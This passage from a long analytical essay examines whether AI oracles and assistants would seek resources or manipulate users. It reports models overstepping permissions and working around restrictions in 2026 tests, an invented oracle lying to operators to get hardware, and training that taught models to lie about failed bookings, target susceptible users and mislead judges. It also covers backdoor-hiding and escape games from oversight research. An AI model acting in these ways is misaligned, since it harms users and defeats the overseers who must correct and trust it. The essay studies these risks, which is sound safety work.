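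An oracle can also judge its limits from a general sense of which questions are difficult, without any special knowledge of itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, models had some idea of which exam subjects they would find hard, with a correlation of 0.43. They did almost as well when asked about AI agents in general (0.40), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's difficulties better than its own answers did (0.62).

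The argument also assumes that the oracle manages its own learning, but developers do most of this for today's assistants. They choose the data, run the training and usually don't change the weights while people use the model. So far, assistants have therefore become very capable without directing much of their own learning. This may change as developers give them more responsibility for research, including research on their successors.

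Even so, the argument is right that an assistant that has read about computers already knows that it runs on them and that more computing power often gives better answers. Safety has to depend on the assistant having no goal that the extra power would serve, or no means of getting it, because it can't depend on keeping the assistant from connecting those two facts.

The second premise of the threshold claim is therefore weak on self-awareness. Current assistants can state the basic facts about themselves, and they often recognise tests. Researchers dispute whether assistants have any special knowledge of their own tendencies, and the best evidence is against it for behaviour across many situations. Seeking resources would hardly require that knowledge, since a system can know that it runs on hardware without knowing how often it gives in to objections about chemistry. The newest models also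 use what they know of their situation in some decisions. Researchers have mostly observed this in audits and artificial tasks, and it is much less clear whether an assistant ever adjusts an ordinary answer, such as advice about a restaurant, with its own training or replacement in mind.

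## Long-term planning and the pursuit of resources

An assistant that knows it runs on computers would seek more of them only if it had a goal they would help it achieve and a way to get them. According to the usual argument, the goal could be answering questions well, and long-term planning could enable the assistant to get more computers.

### Why a question-answerer might want more hardware

Suppose developers reward an oracle only for accuracy. The argument then has four steps.

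1. The oracle chooses whatever it expects to earn the best score.
2. More computing power usually allows more accurate answers, because the oracle can check more cases or reason for longer.
3. The oracle can work out how to get that power, and its score doesn't suffer for doing so.
4. It therefore tries to get more computing power.

The oracle doesn't have to value hardware for its own sake, and the same reasoning covers electricity, money and staying switched on. The third step involves planning. A pure oracle can't order a machine itself, so it has to get one through its operators, and it benefits only later, when it answers other questions.

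In an invented example, an oracle scores 0.80 per answer on its current machine and would score 0.95 on a bigger one. If it uses one answer to report an alarming fault that doesn't exist, that answer scores 0, but the operators buy the bigger machine. Over six questions, the oracle would score 4.80 by answering honestly and 4.75 by lying once at the start. Over seven, it would score 5.60 by answering honestly and 5.70 by lying. The oracle is equally capable in both cases, but looking ahead makes the lie worthwhile only if it expects the seventh question.

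### Shortening the oracle's horizon

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered two precautions that would remove this incentive. One is to reset the oracle after every answer. If the oracle cares only about the current question, a new machine would arrive too late to help answer it. The reset also erases any plan the oracle had begun.

The other precaution is to make the oracle discount later rewards. In the example, suppose the questions never end and each answer counts for a fraction d of the one before. Honesty is then worth 0.80/(1 − d) and the trick is worth 0.95d/(1 − d), so if d is below about 0.84, the oracle does better by answering honestly and leaving its operators alone.

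The objection is that a series of short-term goals can serve a long-term one. Even an oracle that cares only about its current answer has a reason to ask for a slightly larger share of the building's computers if that would improve the answer. If it gains 5% more computing power with each answer, its power grows about 130-fold over a hundred answers, even though it never looks beyond the current question. Resetting the oracle clears its memory but leaves the extra computers connected. The operators could refuse any of these requests, but each would look too small to worry about.

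Resets also do little about a single question with no deadline.

### The Riemann hypothesis

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the Solar System into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and states that all those that govern the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. The AI has unlimited time and no restrictions on its actions, and it values only a proof, so converting another planet is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a proof at all.

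Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each worked on part of the job. They ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from mathematicians' previous 41.6%.

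The full proof came in November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, found it while working with Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it the next day.

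*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude shared the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked together in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a suitable version of the real problem, and Claude then got well ahead of him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

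The proof clearly took an enormous amount of work, but no outsider has a good estimate of the computing power it used. Alpöge hasn't disclosed the amount, though Anthropic presumably supplied it. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation as the blogger's own project, which cost $1,300. The guess rests partly on the proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean and partly on Alpöge's remark that the draft ran to over 250,000 pages. Alpöge later admitted that the page count was a joke, and Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

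Bostrom's AI seizes its computing power. Claude used what people gave it, and none of these accounts describes it taking other machines. An AI can therefore help settle the Riemann hypothesis without first seizing vast resources, and the computers a company already had were apparently enough.

Sumner's attempt in August is closer to Bostrom's story, because the question was too hard for Claude with the resources it had. Claude wrote up its partial result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had also doubted at first that it could make progress, and most of Sumner's messages were encouragement, such as "keep going", which Bostrom's AI would not have needed.

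Neither case is much evidence of how a system with other aims or more freedom would behave. Claude already had plenty of computing power, and someone was willing to let it continue, so it had little to gain by taking more. Giving a company credit card and no supervision to a model trained to get the proof by any means would be a much harder test, but also a reckless one.

Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning anyway. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, and expects the methods behind it to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Persuading operators to buy hardware is probably more like planning a wedding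 than proving a theorem, so if Williams is right, an oracle could excel at mathematics and still be bad at it.

### Time horizon and breadth of action

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes two dimensions that help explain why Bostrom's AI is so dangerous. One is time horizon, or how far ahead a system looks when it chooses an action by its consequences. The other is breadth, or how wide a range of actions it can choose from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses moves for their effect on the whole game, but it can only place stones. An AI personal assistant that worked for years on someone's success and happiness, and could use the internet and run programs, would score highly on both.

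A pure oracle has a narrower range of actions than that assistant, and its time horizon depends largely on what its developers reward.

A model learning to predict text is scored on how well it predicts the next fragment of a word, so it can't improve its score by arranging anything for later. It may still learn a good deal about planning, because people write with plans in mind and characters in novels carry out plans. Developers also sometimes train a model on worked solutions that they kept because the final answer was right. The model then still predicts one fragment at a time, but from texts that developers selected for their outcomes.

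When raters score single replies, the planning horizon extends only to the end of the reply. A bigger computer tomorrow can't raise the score of an answer today, but longer reasoning sometimes can. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models began to write much longer chains of reasoning while training on problems with checkable answers. The model was using more computing power, though only in a very mild sense. It didn't need a plan to do so, because training could produce this behavior by strengthening long reasoning whenever it led to right answers.

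If developers score whole conversations, an early message can raise the score by affecting what happens later. An assistant might use its first reply to ask what the user already knows, which is good practice. But if the score is the user's satisfaction at the end, the assistant might also raise it by lowering the user's expectations at the start.

Long tasks with tools extend the horizon further and allow more kinds of actions. A model that has to repair a large program may take hundreds of actions before anyone scores the result, and it often helps to acquire resources first. The model could install a missing package, start more subagents, or use a password that someone left in a file. Developers want it to install the package, usually allow it to start subagents, and don't want it to use the password. A score that depends only on whether the repaired program works rewards all three actions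 equally.

Steinhardt cites experiments from 2022 in which AI agents exploited flaws in their rewards more often when they were larger, had trained for longer or had finer control over their actions. Capability therefore matters, but two equally capable models could differ greatly in how much they pursue resources if one had trained on single replies and the other on week-long projects. The claim that danger begins only at superhuman capability leaves out that difference.

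### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives a model many software tasks of different lengths, then fits a curve to the successes and failures to estimate the length at which the model would succeed half the time. In March 2025, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about an hour, and its estimates for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

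In February 2026, METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Developers have released stronger models since then, and by December 2026 the best ones often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

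These figures are less direct evidence about planning than they seem, because METR's "time horizon" doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans. A programmer can finish a week's work by fixing one error message after another, without planning more than a few hours ahead. Software also gives quick and accurate feedback, which a sceptical operator might not. And a model that succeeds half the time on day-long tasks will be reliable only on much shorter ones.

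Even so, current models do seem able to pursue a goal through a long series of steps. In Anthropic's account of the August attempt, two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped to write the paper. Claude also had subagents search 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result. A plan to obtain hardware would require similarly organised work towards a distant result.

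### Working around restrictions

In 2026, several reports described models going beyond their permissions to finish a task. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, both reported that Claude models with tools had taken unauthorised actions on real outside systems during tests. Anthropic also reported unintended actions on real websites, and in most of those cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

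This behaviour resembles the third step of the resource argument, because the models needed something to finish their tasks and found ways to get it without permission. They apparently sought access for the task at hand, and the reports don't describe them building up computing power or money for later. Some of the cases also came from security tests in which the models were assigned to break into systems and wrongly told that the targets were simulated. Together, the cases are therefore better evidence that models will overstep a limit to finish a job than that they seek resources in general.

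These cases still cast some doubt on the premise that seeking resources requires long-range planning. The models needed to plan only far enough to get around the immediate obstacle, and they were able to. A model could gain substantial resources through a series of such steps, as in the case of the oracle that asked for 5% more computing power each time.

But this is evidence about agents more than about pure answerers. A model with tools can try a password itself, whereas an oracle can only suggest that someone else try it. That person may refuse, ask why, or not bother, any of which stops the plan. The same model can often serve as both agent and answerer, so an oracle may well have the ability these agents showed. But it lacks their opportunities to use it, and we don't know whether the tendency to work around obstacles carries over from tasks with tools to ordinary advice.

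### Why answerers tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this protection is unlikely to last. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure Gwern describes comes mostly from people. A system that only gives advice has to wait for someone to read the advice, decide and act. A company that lets its system act directly saves that person's time and wages, and in a business such as share trading it also gains speed. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

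Gwern's other argument applies even when people only want answers. A system can often answer better if it chooses what to look up, which calculations to run and when to stop. It can learn faster if it also chooses what to learn from. These choices are all actions, so the best system for answering questions will tend to be an agent internally. Karnofsky's hope of separating the calculation from the action looks less promising if the calculation consists of thousands of small actions.

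Sumner, for example, asked Claude a question in pure mathematics, the kind people imagined asking an oracle. The useful output was a paper, and to produce it Claude ran commands, downloaded articles and directed subagents. A model that could only write one reply would probably not have found the result.

Gwern's argument is about incentives, so it doesn't prove that every oracle must become an agent. A hospital might accept slower and somewhat worse advice to have a doctor make each decision. Developers can also let a system act freely inside a sealed computer and allow only its final answer out. Such a system is still an oracle, but keeping it from pursuing resources outside the computer depends on the seal. In some of the 2026 tests, the seal failed because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet.

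## Manipulation that training produces without any plan

An oracle that lies to get a bigger machine has to look several questions ahead, but training can make an assistant flatter people without looking ahead at all. The system that told the man with chest pain what he wanted to hear had no representation of what he would do next. Agreeing with people or praising them at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy.

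### How selection replaces foresight

A language model gives varied answers to the same question because it picks each word partly at random. If misleading answers happen to score slightly better than honest ones, training makes them more common. The scores already reflect what people liked, so the model doesn't need to predict what people will like.

Suppose an assistant flatters the user in 1% of its answers and is candid in the rest. Flattering answers get an average approval score of 0.75 and candid ones 0.70. In each round, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to the power of its average score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.75 − 0.70) = e^0.05, an increase of about 5%. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, flattery makes up 11% of answers after 50 rounds, 50% after ln(99)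 / 0.05 ≈ 92 rounds and 99% after 184.

In this example, the assistant flatters more often but not more skilfully. In practice, some flattering answers would score higher than others, so training would also favour more effective flattery.

Developers usually limit this growth by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. With the standard penalty, training eventually multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.05/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, flattery levels off at about 2.7% of answers, and if β is 0.01, it levels off at about 60%. The effect of the same slight preference among raters therefore depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

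In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters don't always prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested this on factual questions that invited the model to agree with a mistake. The researchers sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction usually did at least as well. But a model can still learn to agree on the questions where agreement scores well and to correct people on the rest.

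### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

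OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

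The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward. But the account fits the mechanism well, and it doesn't require the model to have foreseen anyone's reaction. It also shows why a trial with users may not catch the problem. If training went wrong because it rewarded users' approval, asking another group of users whether they approve repeats the error. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of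 OpenAI, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

Other developers have also trained on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The paper recommends combining this score with checks on accuracy and safety, because the score alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

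### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model's only reward is user approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones.

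They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users described a temptation, such as drinking or gambling, and rated the model well if it encouraged them. The model learned to do so.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of it.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings later. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.
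- Users with strong political opinions got strong agreement, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion weights, developed similar problems.

The researchers then made the therapy-style chats more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a minority, called "gameable", reward harmful encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user. One described a 49-year-old IT manager with high blood pressure who had repeatedly failed to give up smoking and was easily influenced by apparent authorities. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the profiles didn't say that these users were gullible.

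Training can produce this because it scores each answer together with the user profile that precedes it. Encouragement scores well after one kind of profile and badly after another, so the model learns to encourage the first kind of user more and the second less. The model needs some representation of the user, but it doesn't need to predict what that user will do after reading the answer.

The trained model may still end up with something like a plan. When the researchers later let it reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often showed a willingness to deceive the user to that end. They hadn't used written reasoning during training, and such reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its answer. The scratchpads are therefore weak evidence of a plan, but they make it harder to rule one out.

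Behaviour alone may also fail to show whether a model flatters out of trained habit or in a deliberate attempt to win approval. On its alignment blog, OpenAI discusses a model led to believe that its grader prefers a certain style of code. If the model adopts the style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like that style too. OpenAI's solution is to make the grader's preference conflict with the user's or the developer's and see which one the model follows. A similar test could help to distinguish habitual flattery from deliberate flattery.

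### Making wrong answers more convincing

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model better at misleading real people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the code, with ten minutes per program.

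The reading model was trained with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a setup that imitated how the students checked code. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

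| Task and reward | Change in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. The people judging them used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

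When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the reading results. (Carroll also co-led the study on user feedback.) They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

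They repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer model, gave it the full stories, and made several other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling while reward increased, as it had before. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had truncated about a third of the problems. They accept that, in general, training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

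Their criticism is convincing, so Wen and colleagues' reading results show only what training can do when whoever scores the answers can't check them, not how often ordinary training produces the same result. Scorers of real assistants sometimes face this problem, for example when they judge medical advice without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) studied models that compete for customers, voters and readers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred.

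In the headline findings, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. "Sales" and "engagement" mean how often simulated people preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, and their gains are percentage points above an even split. The table gives the results for each model. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

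| Model and training | Sales gain | Deceptive pitches, before → after | Engagement gain | Posts with disinformation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, audience's choices | +0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, audience's choices | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and comments | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

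The 6.3% and the 14.0% come from different versions of Llama. In the version that gained 6.3 points, deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The 188.6% increase is nearly a tripling, but from a low starting point, and more than 95% of the posts still contained no disinformation that GPT-4o detected. Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive.

Training for popularity therefore favours whatever the audience prefers among the messages the model happens to write, which isn't always deception. With Llama's posts, the audience apparently didn't prefer falsehood. Still, most of the harmful behaviours that El and Zou measured became more common, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

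The rows labelled "choices and comments" are less clear evidence of manipulation without foresight. In those versions, the researchers also trained the model to predict what the audience would think of each message, which is close to teaching it an influence model. But Qwen's rate of disinformation still more than doubled when it was trained only on choices.

### Adding a goal in the prompt

A manipulative goal can also come from the prompt. The benchmark *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn conversations. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for each of 15 kinds of manipulation, such as flattery, invented facts and emotional blackmail.

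The researchers then changed the instructions for two of the models. In one condition, they told the model to pursue a particular outcome, such as steering the user to a certain option or making the user more dependent on it. In the other, they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's average score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 in the first condition and fell by 1.41 in the second. Its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 in the first and fell by 1.03 in the second. With GPT-5.4, the simulated user's resistance to manipulation hardly changed in either condition.

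The standard instructions gave DeepSeek a "hidden KPI", or secret performance target, and a list of the user's weaknesses, although Yue and colleagues describe some of its manipulation under those instructions as spontaneous. None of the results therefore show what the model would do without a goal, and the instructions to be objective are probably the closest comparison. The manipulation scores may also be too high, because the judge had instructions not to give zeros lightly, and they correlated only moderately (0.46) with human ratings.

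The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a prompted goal can change how a model manipulates people, but it is weak evidence of how much manipulation comes from training alone. GPT-5.4's results do suggest that training can make a model resist an instruction to manipulate, as well as make it manipulative without one.

### When repeated training changes the users

In all these experiments, training changed the model's answers to suit the audience. A model could also raise its score by influencing the audience in ways that favor its answers, much as the bank oracle made its forecast come true. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when training would reward this.

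In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a news site's software is scored on how well it predicts what people will click on. It can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes, or by making those tastes more predictable. If training scores each prediction separately, the software gets no credit today for having changed a reader yesterday, even though that change can make today's predictions more accurate. The researchers call this a hidden incentive.

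Adding a second, slower layer of selection can reveal the incentive for a system to change its surroundings. The method trains many copies of a system side by side, regularly discards the worst-performing fifth, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the best. This outer layer compares the copies after their earlier actions have taken effect, so it can favour those that change their surroundings in ways that improve their performance.

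In a simple game that illustrates this, a system chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point but raises its reward in the next round by a full point. Always defecting earns −0.5 per round and always cooperating earns 0, but a system that adjusts only to its immediate reward should learn to defect. Without the outer layer, the systems almost always learned to defect, as intended. With the outer layer and a large population of copies, they often learned to cooperate. No individual system had to look beyond the current round, because the outer layer kept the systems whose earlier choices had raised their reward.

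Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The outer layer made the software more accurate, but it made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only in systems with more than 60% accuracy. This is a kind of capability threshold, but a very low one, because the software was a tiny neural network.

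They also tried moving the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

An AI company could create a similar outer layer without meaning to. Suppose it releases several versions of an assistant, keeps the one whose users return most often, and builds the next version from it. Some versions may bring users back by being useful and others by making them more dependent, and the company's choice rewards both. OpenAI looks at usage patterns when it tests new versions, and the developers who trained on Love reactions justified using that signal partly by its correlation with long-term retention. Neither case provides direct evidence that the practice has made users more dependent.

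Repeated training can also spread a habit from one model to the next. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI explains in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* that the habit spread because later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere.

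OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to notice, but a slight tendency to reassure people could spread the same way and be much harder to spot.

### The defender's reply

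A defender of the threshold claim can accept that training produces sycophancy and reply that this is a different and lesser danger.

Training can strengthen only answers that the model already gives occasionally, and only for effects that the scorers encountered. If a scheme takes six months to work, scorers rate its first step without seeing the result. Selection should therefore produce tricks that work within a conversation or two, such as praise, agreement and a confident tone. These tricks work on people who resemble the scorers, but they should fail when circumstances change, because the system doesn't understand why they worked.

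Such habits can also be corrected once someone notices them, and a habit repeated in millions of conversations is hard to miss. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. The software company Cursor retrains its coding assistant on real users' responses, with a new version every five hours according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The assistant learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands and asking needless questions instead of editing code, and Cursor found both problems. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* argues that exploiting the reward is a bigger risk with real users but also harder for a model to get away with.

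A system that could plan would be worse, because it could invent a trick for one person, use it once and hide it from anyone able to correct the system. On this view, sycophancy is a product defect, and the danger that the early writers described still begins only at superhuman capability.

The results from Williams and colleagues support part of this reply. All the harmful behaviour they report developed in conversations of one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. That is some evidence that long schemes are hard for selection to find, although it may mostly reflect the training methods of 2024. But the limit to what the model already does gave less protection than it seems to. The original model had behaved almost entirely well, and random variation in its answers was still enough to start it towards lying about bookings.

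The claim that the tricks are shallow is weaker. A model that singles out the susceptible 2% of users is doing more than flattering everybody. The harmful behaviour also carried over to related topics, and often to quite different kinds of conversation. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* similarly reports that models trained on five games with exploitable flaws applied what they had learned to new tasks, and that other models learned it by training on their outputs.

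Even so, a model can target users by learning to associate certain cues with certain answers. That is closer to how o3 appears to persuade people than to planning theory of mind, and it would probably fail against a silent, suspicious keeper. The defender is right that selection doesn't automatically produce planning theory of mind, but few users are like that keeper.

The weakest part of the reply is its claim that developers can correct the problem once they notice it, because the problem can be hard to notice. The change in GPT-4o's behaviour was relatively easy to notice because it affected a great many people. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of reading none from those users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original.

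Some of the attempted corrections made detection harder. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

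Cursor's argument depends on what its users want. Programmers want code that works, so they soon notice when the assistant breaks something. Someone who wants permission to gamble may be delighted with a bad answer and never report it.

The main limitation of these experiments is that a language model played every user. Simulated users probably reward flattery more consistently than real ones, and their profiles may reveal their weaknesses more clearly. Both would make targeting easier to learn. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. The results are therefore strong evidence that selection can produce targeted manipulation without a planner, but weaker evidence that it has done so in products.

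### Which onset comes earlier

Selection during training makes the first attempt at manipulation come earlier, because it requires only that a model's answers vary and that a scorer sometimes prefers a misleading one. By April 2025 at the latest, an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people was giving such misleading answers.

Training also makes manipulation succeed regularly sooner, at least with people who resemble the scorers. An answer that earns a high score by flattering a user has already worked on that user, and training reinforces it for that reason. A system that plans its first manipulation has no such record and may well fail.

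The mechanism does much less to bring forward a planned catastrophe. Nobody has scored an assistant on taking over a country's health service, so training can't have directly strengthened answers that would lead to a takeover. Those answers could become more common only if scorers also liked each one, and there is no reason to expect that of most of them. Harm that builds up from slightly too reassuring medical answers is different, because scorers liked that kind of answer.

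## More capable than whom? Skill relative to the questioner

The flattering answer that satisfied the man with chest pain would probably not have satisfied his sister, the cardiologist. If the threshold for manipulation depends on the questioner's skill in this way, a claim that manipulation begins "at human level" needs to specify which human.

### Putting both sides on one scale

Chess ratings give a precise version of the relative view. In the system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with a lead of d points has an expected success rate of

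1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose an oracle and a questioner both have ratings, and the oracle wins if it manipulates the questioner. The oracle's chance of winning is 50% if their ratings are equal, 76% if it leads by 200 points and 91% if it leads by 400. Only the difference matters, so adding 300 points to both ratings changes nothing. There is no sudden jump when the oracle overtakes the questioner, because its chance of winning rises only slightly, from just under half to just over half.

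An oracle 400 points behind would still succeed 9% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who sees through one trick may be more careful afterwards. But an assistant that someone consults every day gets many more than ten attempts.

### Weaker systems checking stronger ones

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) uses such ratings to study language models that try to get past other language models. It calls the attacker Houdini and the checker the Guard, and gives each model a separate rating for each role. It then compares these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

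They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability in three stages. Below some level, extra ability makes no difference because the player can't play at all, like a toddler at a chessboard. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until it levels off, as it does in noughts and crosses once both players are perfect. The end of the first stage is an absolute threshold. In the second stage, the stronger player's lead matters, and so does the steepness of the line. If each extra point of general ability adds only half a point of skill, a 400-point lead in ability becomes a 200-point lead in skill, and the stronger player wins 76% of the time instead of 91%.

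The four games gave different patterns:

- In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out who it is. Both roles improved with general ability, but the Guards improved faster.
- In Debate, two models defended opposite answers and a third judged them. Better models made better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hid a malicious function in a program. More capable Houdinis did better, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The working ones were no harder to spot.
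- In a role-play about an AI escaping from a company, Guards improved with general ability and Houdinis hardly did.

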